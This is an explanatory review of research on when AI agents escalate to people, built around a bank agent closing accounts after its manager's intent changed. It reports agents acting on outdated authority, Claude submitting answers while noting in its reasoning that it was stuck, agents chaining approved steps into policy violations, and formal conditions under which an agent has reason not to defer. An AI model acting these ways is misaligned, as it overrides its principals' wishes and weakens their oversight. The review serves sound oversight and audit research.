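Models differ widely in when they escalate a decision to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict real human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then choose between acting on the prediction and escalating. Each model was also given a hint about how accurate such predictions usually were. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the hinted accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. The researchers also estimated each model's confidence in its predictions without the hint, and found it was too high in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition.

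Training a small model on worked examples of the cost calculation fixed much of this. The model then made the right choice almost every time, even on a kind of decision it hadn't trained on. Without the hint, it made up accuracy figures and was right about 84% of the time.

The hints came from past decisions, which is a problem when intent changes. If the manager's agent has closed 200 accounts without a complaint, its record makes the next closure look almost certainly fine, and her phone call doesn't change that record.

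Raising the stakes does little to make agents ask. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave five combinations of model and software 2,208 variants of routine technical requests, such as deleting an old branch of code. They varied how clearly the request identified its target and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the possible damage was contained and in 64.0% when it affected a shared or live system. They asked more often as the target became less clear. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives the agent an obvious question to ask ("which branch?"), while danger doesn't show the agent that any particular fact is missing. The same is true when people change what they want without telling the agent.

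A timer can prompt the agent to ask even when nothing suggests that the user's intent has changed, but the model may be bad at tracking time. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models on conversations with gaps between messages. The models often failed to account for the time that had passed when deciding whether to use a tool again or rely on an earlier result. It would be safer for the surrounding software to run the timer.

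*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes software that does so. Each grant of authority expires after a set time or number of turns, or once the agent has achieved the intended effect. The software can then ask the user, prepare a draft for review, or reclassify the user's latest request. Reclassifying wouldn't help the client, because the latest request is still the one from Friday.

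### How well agents ask for missing information

Several experiments described here remove information from a task and record whether the agent asks for it. This is close to testing whether an agent asks about a change that has left no trace, but no experiment described here tests that directly.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks and put three to five gaps in each. A gap could be a missing value, an ambiguous phrase or a contradiction. Agents could put questions to a simulated person, and couldn't realistically pass without resolving every gap. Each model had three attempts at a task, and these are the shares of tasks it solved at least once:

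| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, must ask | Programming tasks, full information | Programming tasks, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

Because the marking is all-or-nothing, the drop overstates how bad the agents' questions were. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps. If it had an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps, it would ask about all four in only about 14% of attempts.

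The models failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing and kept working from wrong beliefs. Claude often detected a problem but didn't act on it. In 45% of the failures the researchers classed as alignment failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

Most of the gaps became visible only as the agent worked. When Claude could read the task description but not explore the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. Exploring the bank's database can't help in the same way with the manager's promise, because the database contains no sign of it.

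The simulated person also answered only questions aimed at a particular gap, and replied "irrelevant question" to anything else. Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in the field it hadn't trained on. But the manager's agent needs to ask a broad question, such as "Has anything changed since Friday?", and this training would presumably have penalized it.

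*CLEAT* (2026) also reports gains from training. Its agent asked a question in response to 85.6% of vague instructions, and chose correctly between asking and answering for about 84% of vague and clear instructions combined. The manager's request would look like a clear instruction.

### When the missing information is a limit

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the weekend case, because some of its tests leave out a restriction on what the agent may do. The researchers prepared 48 tasks, each in seven versions: one complete, and six that left the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or unstated. Five recent models, each in four kinds of agent software, attempted every version three times, for 20,160 runs in total. The researchers marked each run against the full original task, including any rule they had withheld.

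| What was missing | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both | Estimate for both if questions had been answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, such as which data source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| A constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

An agent that has not been told its goal has trouble finishing, which often leads it to ask. A missing constraint does not make the task harder to finish, and agents rarely asked about constraints. Answering the questions they did ask would therefore have raised the success rate only from zero to about 3%, assuming that an agent that gets an answer does as well as one given the full task from the start.

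The marking is harsh, because nobody had told the agents the rule. But the manager's agent is in the same position on Sunday. Her promise is a constraint that its instructions leave out, and the closures go smoothly anyway.

An agent can get the right result without asking a question it should have asked. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that operate websites using images from the user's point of view. In one set of 112 runs with ambiguous requests, 78 ended with the right item. In 69 of those 78, at least two items still fitted the request when the agent chose one, and the agent had received a clarifying answer in only three of those 69.

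### Asking at the right time

The value of a question also depends on when the agent asks it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, put a limit on the value of an answer that arrives at time *t*:

VOI(*t*) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(*t*))

VOI is the value of the information, and C(*t*) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on what it doesn't know. An answer is less useful when the agent has already done more work based on a wrong assumption.

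In one study, researchers removed information from 84 task variants and supplied it at set points in more than 6,000 runs to measure how timing affected success. In one group of short tasks, agents that never learned the missing goal solved 40% of tasks in at least one of three attempts. Agents that learned the goal a tenth of the way through solved 78%, close to the 80% for agents that had it from the start. Learning it 30% of the way through lowered the success rate to 50%, and learning it 70% of the way through gave no benefit. Information about which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway through. The goal results come from only 18 pairings of task and model, and another group of tasks showed no clear effect of timing.

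When agents decided for themselves whether to ask, they asked late or not at all. In 300 further sessions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its runs, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These models are about a year old, so current ones may behave differently.

Gulati and colleagues recommend confirming the goal within the first few actions. This is good advice when information was missing from the start, but it has the same weakness as approving a plan on Friday. If the agent runs from 5 p.m. that day until 9 a.m. on Monday, the first tenth of the run ends before midnight, about twelve hours before the phone call.

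### The off-switch game

The basic argument for letting a person decide comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. An agent is considering an action that is worth *U* to a person, but it doesn't know *U* for certain. It can act, which yields *U*, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait, so that the person can allow it or switch the agent off. A rational person who knows *U* will allow the action only if *U* is positive. The two approaches are therefore worth:

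- deciding alone: max(E[*U*], 0)
- deferring to the person: E[max(*U*, 0)]

E is the expected value, the average weighted by probability. An agent that decides alone has to choose based on this average, but if it defers, the person removes the bad cases and keeps the good ones. Deferring is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better if the agent thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

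Suppose a closure has a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −50. These values are only illustrative:

- Acting alone: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4
- Deferring to a perfect judge: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9
- Deferring to a judge who catches 13.6% of bad cases: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.864 × 50 = 4.68

The last line uses the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. If the judge refuses at that rate, asking gains only 0.68, so it isn't worthwhile if the penalty for asking is larger than that.

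Deferring can even do harm. If a tired judge catches only 5% of bad closures and wrongly refuses 3% of good ones, deferring is worth 0.97 × 9 − 0.95 × 5 = 3.98, slightly less than acting alone.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) builds the helper's reliability into the decision. It considers a junior model that can pass a task to a more reliable senior one. Leaving aside the cost of any remaining work, the junior should escalate when its confidence is below:

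*q* − *γ*/*L*

Here *q* is the chance that the helper gets the answer right, *γ* is the penalty for asking and *L* is the loss from an error. If the helper is always right, this is the rule that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive. The agent should ask less often when the helper is less reliable.

In the model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the more certain the agent is of *U*, the less it gains from deferring. If it is sure that closing account 4417 is worth +10, acting and deferring are both worth 10, so any time or effort spent asking makes acting the better choice. This was reasonable on Friday. By Sunday the true value is −50, but the agent's estimate hasn't changed. The manager's "no" would now save 50, but the agent can't account for that benefit because it assigns the change no probability.

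*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that five statistics determine the agent's choice. Those statistics describe what the agent believes, so outdated beliefs remain a problem.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their example, an agent has some code that deletes files, and can see whether it is old or modern. Only the user knows which version of the operating system she has. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

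| User's system | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks without saying which code it has, the user does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, for an average value of 1. The best plan is for the agent to run old code without asking and ask only about modern code, which raises the average to 1.75. An agent that serves its user perfectly can therefore have a reason not to defer.

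Similarly, the manager knows about the promise, and her agent can look up whose account it is about to close. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone, so the agent should name the client in its question. Sharing only some of the information is less dependable, because Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the human more information made the best agent defer less.

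### How often to check in

An agent could allow for changes it can't see by becoming less confident over time that intent is still the same. If intent changes at random, an average of *r* times an hour, the chance that it hasn't changed after *t* hours is exp(−*rt*). The designer can use that rate to decide how often the agent should check in.

Suppose the agent asks every *T* hours, each check costs *c*, and outdated work costs *d* an hour. The chance of a change between two checks is about *rT*. As with expiring permissions, the change waits *T*/2 hours on average for the next check, and the agent does outdated work in the meantime. The expected damage in each interval is *rT* × *T*/2 × *d*. Adding the cost of the check and dividing by *T* gives:

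cost per hour ≈ *c*/*T* + *rdT*/2

Frequent checks make the first term large, and infrequent ones make the second large. The total is lowest when the two are equal:

*T* = √(2*c*/(*rd*))

Suppose a check costs $10, intent changes once every 20 hours on average (*r* = 0.05), and outdated work costs $100 an hour. The best interval between checks is then √(20/5) = 2 hours. At that interval, checks and outdated work each cost an average of $5 an hour.

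The main assumption is that somebody knows *r*. A bank could estimate it from past projects, but the estimate would include only the changes that people eventually reported. Even if *r* is really four times higher or lower than assumed, checking every two hours costs only 25% more than checking at the best interval.

The calculation also assumes that changes come at a steady rate, that a change makes all later work outdated, and that the principal is available day and night. Real changes probably cluster around events such as meetings and phone calls. The manager's promise affects only three accounts, so most of the agent's work remains useful.

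The assumption that every check reveals the change is more dangerous. If the manager clicks "continue" without thinking of the client, the agent will keep working from the old instruction until a later check reveals the change. Let *q* now be the chance that a check reveals a change. The agent then does outdated work for an average of *T* × (1/*q* − 1/2) hours. If *q* is as low as 13.6%, the best interval falls from two hours to about 32 minutes, and the total cost rises from $10 to about $37 an hour. The true value of *q* for changes of intent could be much higher or lower.

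### The limits of one person's attention

If a person spends five minutes checking an agent every two hours, one agent takes about 4% of that person's time. Ten agents take 42%, and 50 would take 208%, which is more than two people could cover even without breaks. One person could supervise at most 24 agents and would have no time for anything else. With checks every 32 minutes, even ten agents would take more than 150% of one person's time.

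OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. At the two-hour interval, checking that work would take each person about an hour a day. But this is an average, and OpenAI also reports that more of its researchers now run four or more agents at once.

Checking each agent less often saves time but lets outdated work continue for longer. Combining the agents' questions may be better. If a manager has four agents working from the same request, the manager could review one list of the customers the agents are about to affect and notice a change relevant to all four.

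### Asking before an irreversible step

A regular check suits work that does damage gradually. For a single step that nobody can undo, the agent can compare the cost of a question with the loss it would risk by going ahead. It should ask when:

(1 − exp(−*rt*)) × loss > *c*

Here *t* is the time since the principal last confirmed what she wanted, and the first part is the chance that her intent has changed since then. With the same illustrative figures, *r* = 0.05 and *c* = $10, the smallest loss that justifies a question falls quickly:

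| Time since last contact | Ask if the loss would exceed |
|---|---|
| 6 minutes | $2,005 |
| 30 minutes | $405 |
| 2 hours | $105 |
| 8 hours | $30 |
| 24 hours | $14 |

This combines stakes, irreversibility and time in one trigger. An agent can reasonably take a step soon after hearing from the manager but need to ask before taking the same step the next day, even if it has learned nothing in between.

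The table assumes that any change of intent would make the step wrong. If a typical change affects only three accounts in 400, closing a particular account is much less likely to be wrong than the table implies. After 24 hours, asking about one closure would be worthwhile only if a mistake cost more than about $1,900. This is another reason to ask a single question about all the remaining closures, grouped by customer.

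The agent may need to ask a question at night, when nobody can answer. It could continue with steps it can undo, such as looking up accounts and preparing a list, and wait to close any accounts until the manager replies.

### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides some of the best evidence of how often people intervene. The company analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies had built on its models.

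Half of all Claude Code turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest turns were getting longer. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell slightly. Some agents now work through the night, so these figures probably understate how long people leave them alone today.

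People also changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share had passed 40%. The share of turns that users interrupted also rose, from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step but keep watching, and intervene when something goes wrong.

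This is plausible, but there are other explanations. New users can refuse an action at the approval prompt, while users who have turned off the prompts have to interrupt the agent. So some of the increase may be corrections that users would once have made by refusing approval. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder work, which needs more human input.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Another Claude model sorted the reasons for 500,000 stops and 500,000 interruptions. The most common were:

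| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
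| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Each of the agent's listed reasons for asking concerns something it could tell it needed, such as a decision or a password. The list isn't complete, but the common reasons don't include checking whether the user still wanted the work. A request for approval might reveal that the user now wanted something different, but the agent would be asking because of the action it had planned.

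If people interrupt 5% to 9% of turns, and 5% of interruptions change the requirements, then roughly two to five turns per 1,000 include such a change. This very rough estimate covers only people who were present and chose to speak, so it doesn't measure how often the user's intent changed without an interruption.

### Interventions at OpenAI

The figures from OpenAI come from its own researchers, who give agents much longer tasks. The company used a model to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the agent succeeded. Over the six months it examined, more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Those are hours of human work, so the agent might have finished a six-hour task in much less time.

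So agents were not completing most of this work alone. OpenAI says they still need significant steering, especially on more complex tasks. But the figure doesn't show that the interventions caused the successes, or how many interventions reflected a change of intent. A researcher might have stepped in to correct a bug, supply a missing fact or ask for a different experiment. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may include work that was technically sound but no longer wanted.

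### Do people step in where it matters?

Intervening selectively saves attention only if people choose the right runs. To test whether they do, a researcher would need to find the runs in which the agent was heading for an unwanted result and count how many of them somebody corrected. Anthropic reports an interruption rate and OpenAI an intervention rate, but neither reports how many of the runs that needed correction received it.

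Human oversight may have gaps, particularly on complex tasks. On Anthropic's public service for developers, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic notes that approving every step becomes less practical as tasks get longer. People may still supervise complex work well by checking its results, but they have fewer chances to correct it along the way. The 67% may be too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

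A run is easiest to correct when the trouble is visible, because a stuck agent, a failed test or a strange message gives the user a reason to look. The manager's agent would show steady progress, with more accounts closed each hour and no errors. If she were supervising ten agents, she would probably spend her time on one that had stopped. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to test. But no error message appears when the agent closes an account whose owner had been promised that it would stay open.

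However, the manager only has to remember, while speaking to the client, that an agent is closing accounts and that this client's may be among them. She doesn't have to detect anything in the agent's work. A short message on Saturday morning listing the customers whose accounts the agent would reach that weekend might be enough for her to think of it during the call.

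## What audit logs can and cannot show

If nothing reminds the manager of her agent during the call, the agent will close the client's accounts, and an auditor will later have to work out why from the logs. That will be too late to prevent the closures, but the auditor will have time to investigate, can read messages that the agent has lost, and can ask the manager what she wanted.

### What agents' logs hold

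Current logs typically record inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors, according to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*. A company's own systems usually add the credential the agent used. Some platforms also record approvals. *Traccia* (2026) describes one that stores each approval decision with the reviewer's name and comments.

*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a fuller format, mainly for coding agents. The session log should include the user's prompts, the model's reasoning, and every tool call with its result. A signed statement links the log to the finished work and names an accountable owner. The statement can include a short description of the intent, but the format has no field for when the owner last confirmed the intent or what has replaced it.

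The signature lets an auditor detect later edits to the statement. As Kainan and Hershman point out, it doesn't show that the statement is complete or true, and it doesn't stop anyone from deleting it.

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, separates the integrity of a record from its ability to answer a question. A record *E* answers a yes-or-no question *D* only if some procedure *f* gets the right answer from the record in every case:

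*f*(*E*) = *D*

No procedure can do this for weekends like Anna's and Beth's, which leave identical records.

One of Janssen's questions is whether an agent's authority was valid when the agent used it. Confirming that it was requires a record showing that somebody granted the authority, that it covered the action, and that it had not expired or been revoked. Such a record is not sufficient, because it could be false. Janssen plans to test the idea by giving expert panels records of the same cases at different levels of detail, but has not yet reported results.

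### Two records of one closure

Suppose the manager types "leave this client's accounts open" at 12:10 on Saturday. That night the software summarises the agent's history and omits her message, and on Sunday the agent closes account 4417. An ordinary log might look like this:

| Time | Event | Credential | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fri 17:04 | `bank close 1032` | closures-agent | Manager chose "Yes, and don't ask again" |
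| Sun 14:10 | `bank close 4417` | closures-agent | Friday's saved rule |
| Sun 14:10 | Account 4417 closed | closures-agent | – |

From the log, an auditor could conclude that the agent closed the account on Sunday afternoon, using its own credential and a permission the manager had given. The log doesn't show whether she still wanted the account closed.

A record designed for judging the closure against her intent would need more:

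| Field | Entry for account 4417 |
|---|---|
| Action | `bank close 4417`, completed Sun 14:10 |
| Instruction relied on | "Close inactive accounts" |
| Given by | The manager, Fri 17:00 |
| Last confirmed | Fri 17:04, when she approved the first closure |
| Replaced by | "Leave this client's accounts open", the manager, Sat 12:10 |
| What the agent could have known | The account's owner, which it looked up on Sat at 20:15; Saturday's message, but only until the summary at 23:40 |

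The auditor can now conclude that the closure went against an instruction the manager had given 26 hours earlier. The summary is the likely cause, so the bank probably should change how the software preserves instructions. Without the last row, the auditor might think the agent had read her message and ignored it.

Much of this information may already be in the agent's transcript, but somebody has to connect it to the closure. The hardest field to fill in is the instruction the agent relied on. If the agent fills it in, the auditor gets the agent's own explanation, which may be wrong. It would be safer for the software to record which of the manager's messages were in the prompt at the time.

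*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) argues that an auditor can't generally work out from ordinary traces which delegation an action ran under, so the software has to record this as the agent acts. The problem grows when agents share the work because, as *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) notes, no single log captures the whole decision. If a subagent closed account 4417, its log might contain only "Close the accounts in this file", while the manager's exception was in the first agent's log.

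To establish what an agent could have known, the auditor needs the information as it stood when the agent acted. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) proposes saving any outside information that a tool reads, along with the time. Otherwise an auditor who opens the client's file on Tuesday might find a note about the promise and blame the agent for missing it, even though the manager added the note on Monday, after the agent had acted. Under agency law, it also matters what an agent should have concluded from the circumstances, so it would help to list sources that the agent could have opened but didn't, such as the manager's calendar.

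If the manager had told nobody about her promise, the "Replaced by" field would be empty. The record would still show that the closure relied on a confirmation 45 hours old, which is a good reason to ask her about it. Her answer would be useful but imperfect evidence, because a complaint might bias her memory toward never having wanted the account closed. An email the client sent on Saturday thanking her for the promise would be more convincing.

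### Approved steps and unauthorised outcomes

Even a log with a genuine approval for every action may not show that anyone agreed to the result. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a hypothetical record with "forty-seven green lights" that doesn't show where the approved steps were leading. People give agents tasks, software checks individual operations, and the harm may appear only in the combined outcome.

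Suppose another customer has three inactive accounts and no others. The manager would happily close any one of them, because the customer would still have two. Over the weekend she approves three separate prompts, and the bank loses the customer. Writing *a*, *b* and *c* for the closures:

approves(*a*), approves(*b*) and approves(*c*) do not imply approves(*a* and *b* and *c*)

If the third prompt told her that the other two accounts were already closed, then she arguably did approve the outcome. But if it showed only an account number, she had no way to see what her third approval would do. The log therefore needs to record what she saw as well as what she clicked, though even then she may have approved the prompt out of habit.

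The approval may also be for a different action from the one the agent took. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) points out that an agent's proposal can change after somebody approves it. To detect this, an auditor would need to compare the text the approver saw with the command that ran.

*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives a software example. An agent diagnosing a fault may change either the code package or the address that receives live traffic, but it must not expose customers to unreviewed code. Each change is acceptable alone, but together they can break that rule. A checker that ignores the agent's earlier actions must make the same decision about the second change whether or not the first has happened.

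Models that check actions one at a time can miss violations that span several actions. In *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026), nine models approved almost every action in sequences designed to break an overall policy, but flagged the violation when given two related runs together. A live agent combined permitted actions into a violation involving consent in 22 of 60 runs. An auditor who reads the whole history can therefore find problems that the individual approvals don't reveal.

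Huang suggests that people approve the desired end state before work begins. The manager could specify that no customer should lose their last account, and an auditor could check the final result against that requirement. As with an approved plan, the record would still need to include when she last confirmed it.

### Re-grading real sessions

Anthropic, for example, audited real work against what users asked for when it compared manual approval with auto mode. A model scored each flagged session from May and June 2026 on two scales from 0 to 10.

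One scale measured the severity of the harm. Overwriting a scratch file on the user's machine scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The other scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, which the model needed to distinguish an agent's mistake from a destructive job the user had requested.

Unrequested harm with a severity score of 7 or more occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

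Because the audit covered only flagged sessions, these percentages aren't rates for ordinary use. Suppose, for illustration, that the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions. Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm would then make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions, which reverses the order. Harm in unflagged sessions would add to both figures.

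The sessions also came only from accounts that had opted in to letting Anthropic use their data, which may exclude companies with sensitive work. Users' choice of mode may also introduce bias.

The model judged intent from the transcript, and there is some evidence that models can do this consistently. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a person and a model separately judged whether agents had exceeded their authorisation in 100 runs, and agreed on 97. In one disagreement, the AI agent was told to send a booking agent some performance dates, and also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers. The person thought this exceeded its authorisation, but the model didn't.

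Two readers can agree about a transcript and both be wrong about what the principal wanted. If the manager never mentioned her promise, a grader would see her request to close inactive accounts and would probably score the closure of account 4417 as requested, so the closure wouldn't count towards either percentage. A grader with the full transcript could do better if the manager had typed her exception, because it could read her message even after the agent had lost it.

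### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires logging and oversight for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring. An agent that closes inactive bank accounts may well fall outside this category, but the Act shows what lawmakers expect when the stakes are higher.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, starts them on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk under the product laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then generally fall under the duties only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

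The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product after its release, and monitor its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must record the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

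*Article 14*, the European Commission's rule on human oversight, requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, override its output, bring it to a safe halt, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The manager would have a working stop button and enough information to use it, but nobody would have to check on Sunday that she still wanted the closures.

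Neither article expressly requires evidence that an authorisation was still current when the system used it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Act requires outcomes such as traceability and oversight but lets companies choose how to achieve them. Huang adds that Article 14 doesn't specify whether people should oversee individual operations or the overall outcome.

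Some researchers argue that companies will need such evidence anyway. Janssen accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of Article 12, but argues that it can't help prove effective oversight under Article 14 if it lacks the information needed to answer the question at issue. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs don't satisfy even Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work. It proposes also recording transfers of authority, the points at which people exercised oversight, and who made the final decision. These are interpretations of the Act, and regulators may not adopt them.

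A European standard could settle some of the detail. The draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) groups the events to log mainly by the purposes in Article 12 and has no separate category for authorisations, though the draft may still change.

### How late a log finds a change

An auditor can find an unwanted action only after the agent has taken it and somebody has recorded the change of intent. If the action happens at time *a* and the record appears at time *r*, the earliest possible discovery is at:

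the first review after max(*a*, *r*)

For the closure at 14:10 on Sunday, the delay depends on both the review schedule and the manager:

| When she records the change | Delay with a daily review at 18:00 | Delay with a weekly review on Friday at 18:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Sat 12:10, in a message to the agent | About 4 hours | About 5 days |
| Mon 9:00, in the client's file | About 28 hours | About 5 days |

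These are the shortest possible delays, because they assume that the reviewer compares the closure with her message or note. If she records nothing, even hourly reviews won't help until the client complains. If the change is on record, more frequent reviews can limit the damage. A review on Sunday evening might stop the agent before it reached the client's other two accounts, but account 4417 would already be closed. Similarly, in the software example, a check on the final state finds the forbidden combination only after both changes have taken effect.

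Other systems may have acted on the closure by then. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that another agent may keep working as though consent still held, and that people or systems later in the process may already have stored the user's data. Reopening account 4417 wouldn't recall a final statement that another agent had sent to the client.

The log may also be deleted before anyone needs it. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Banks must keep them with the records that financial services law requires, which may mean keeping them longer. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* points out that the Act requires technical documentation to be kept for ten years. The owner of an inactive account might not look at it for a year,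 so a company that kept its logs for only six months could still have its agent's technical documentation but no record of why the agent closed the account.
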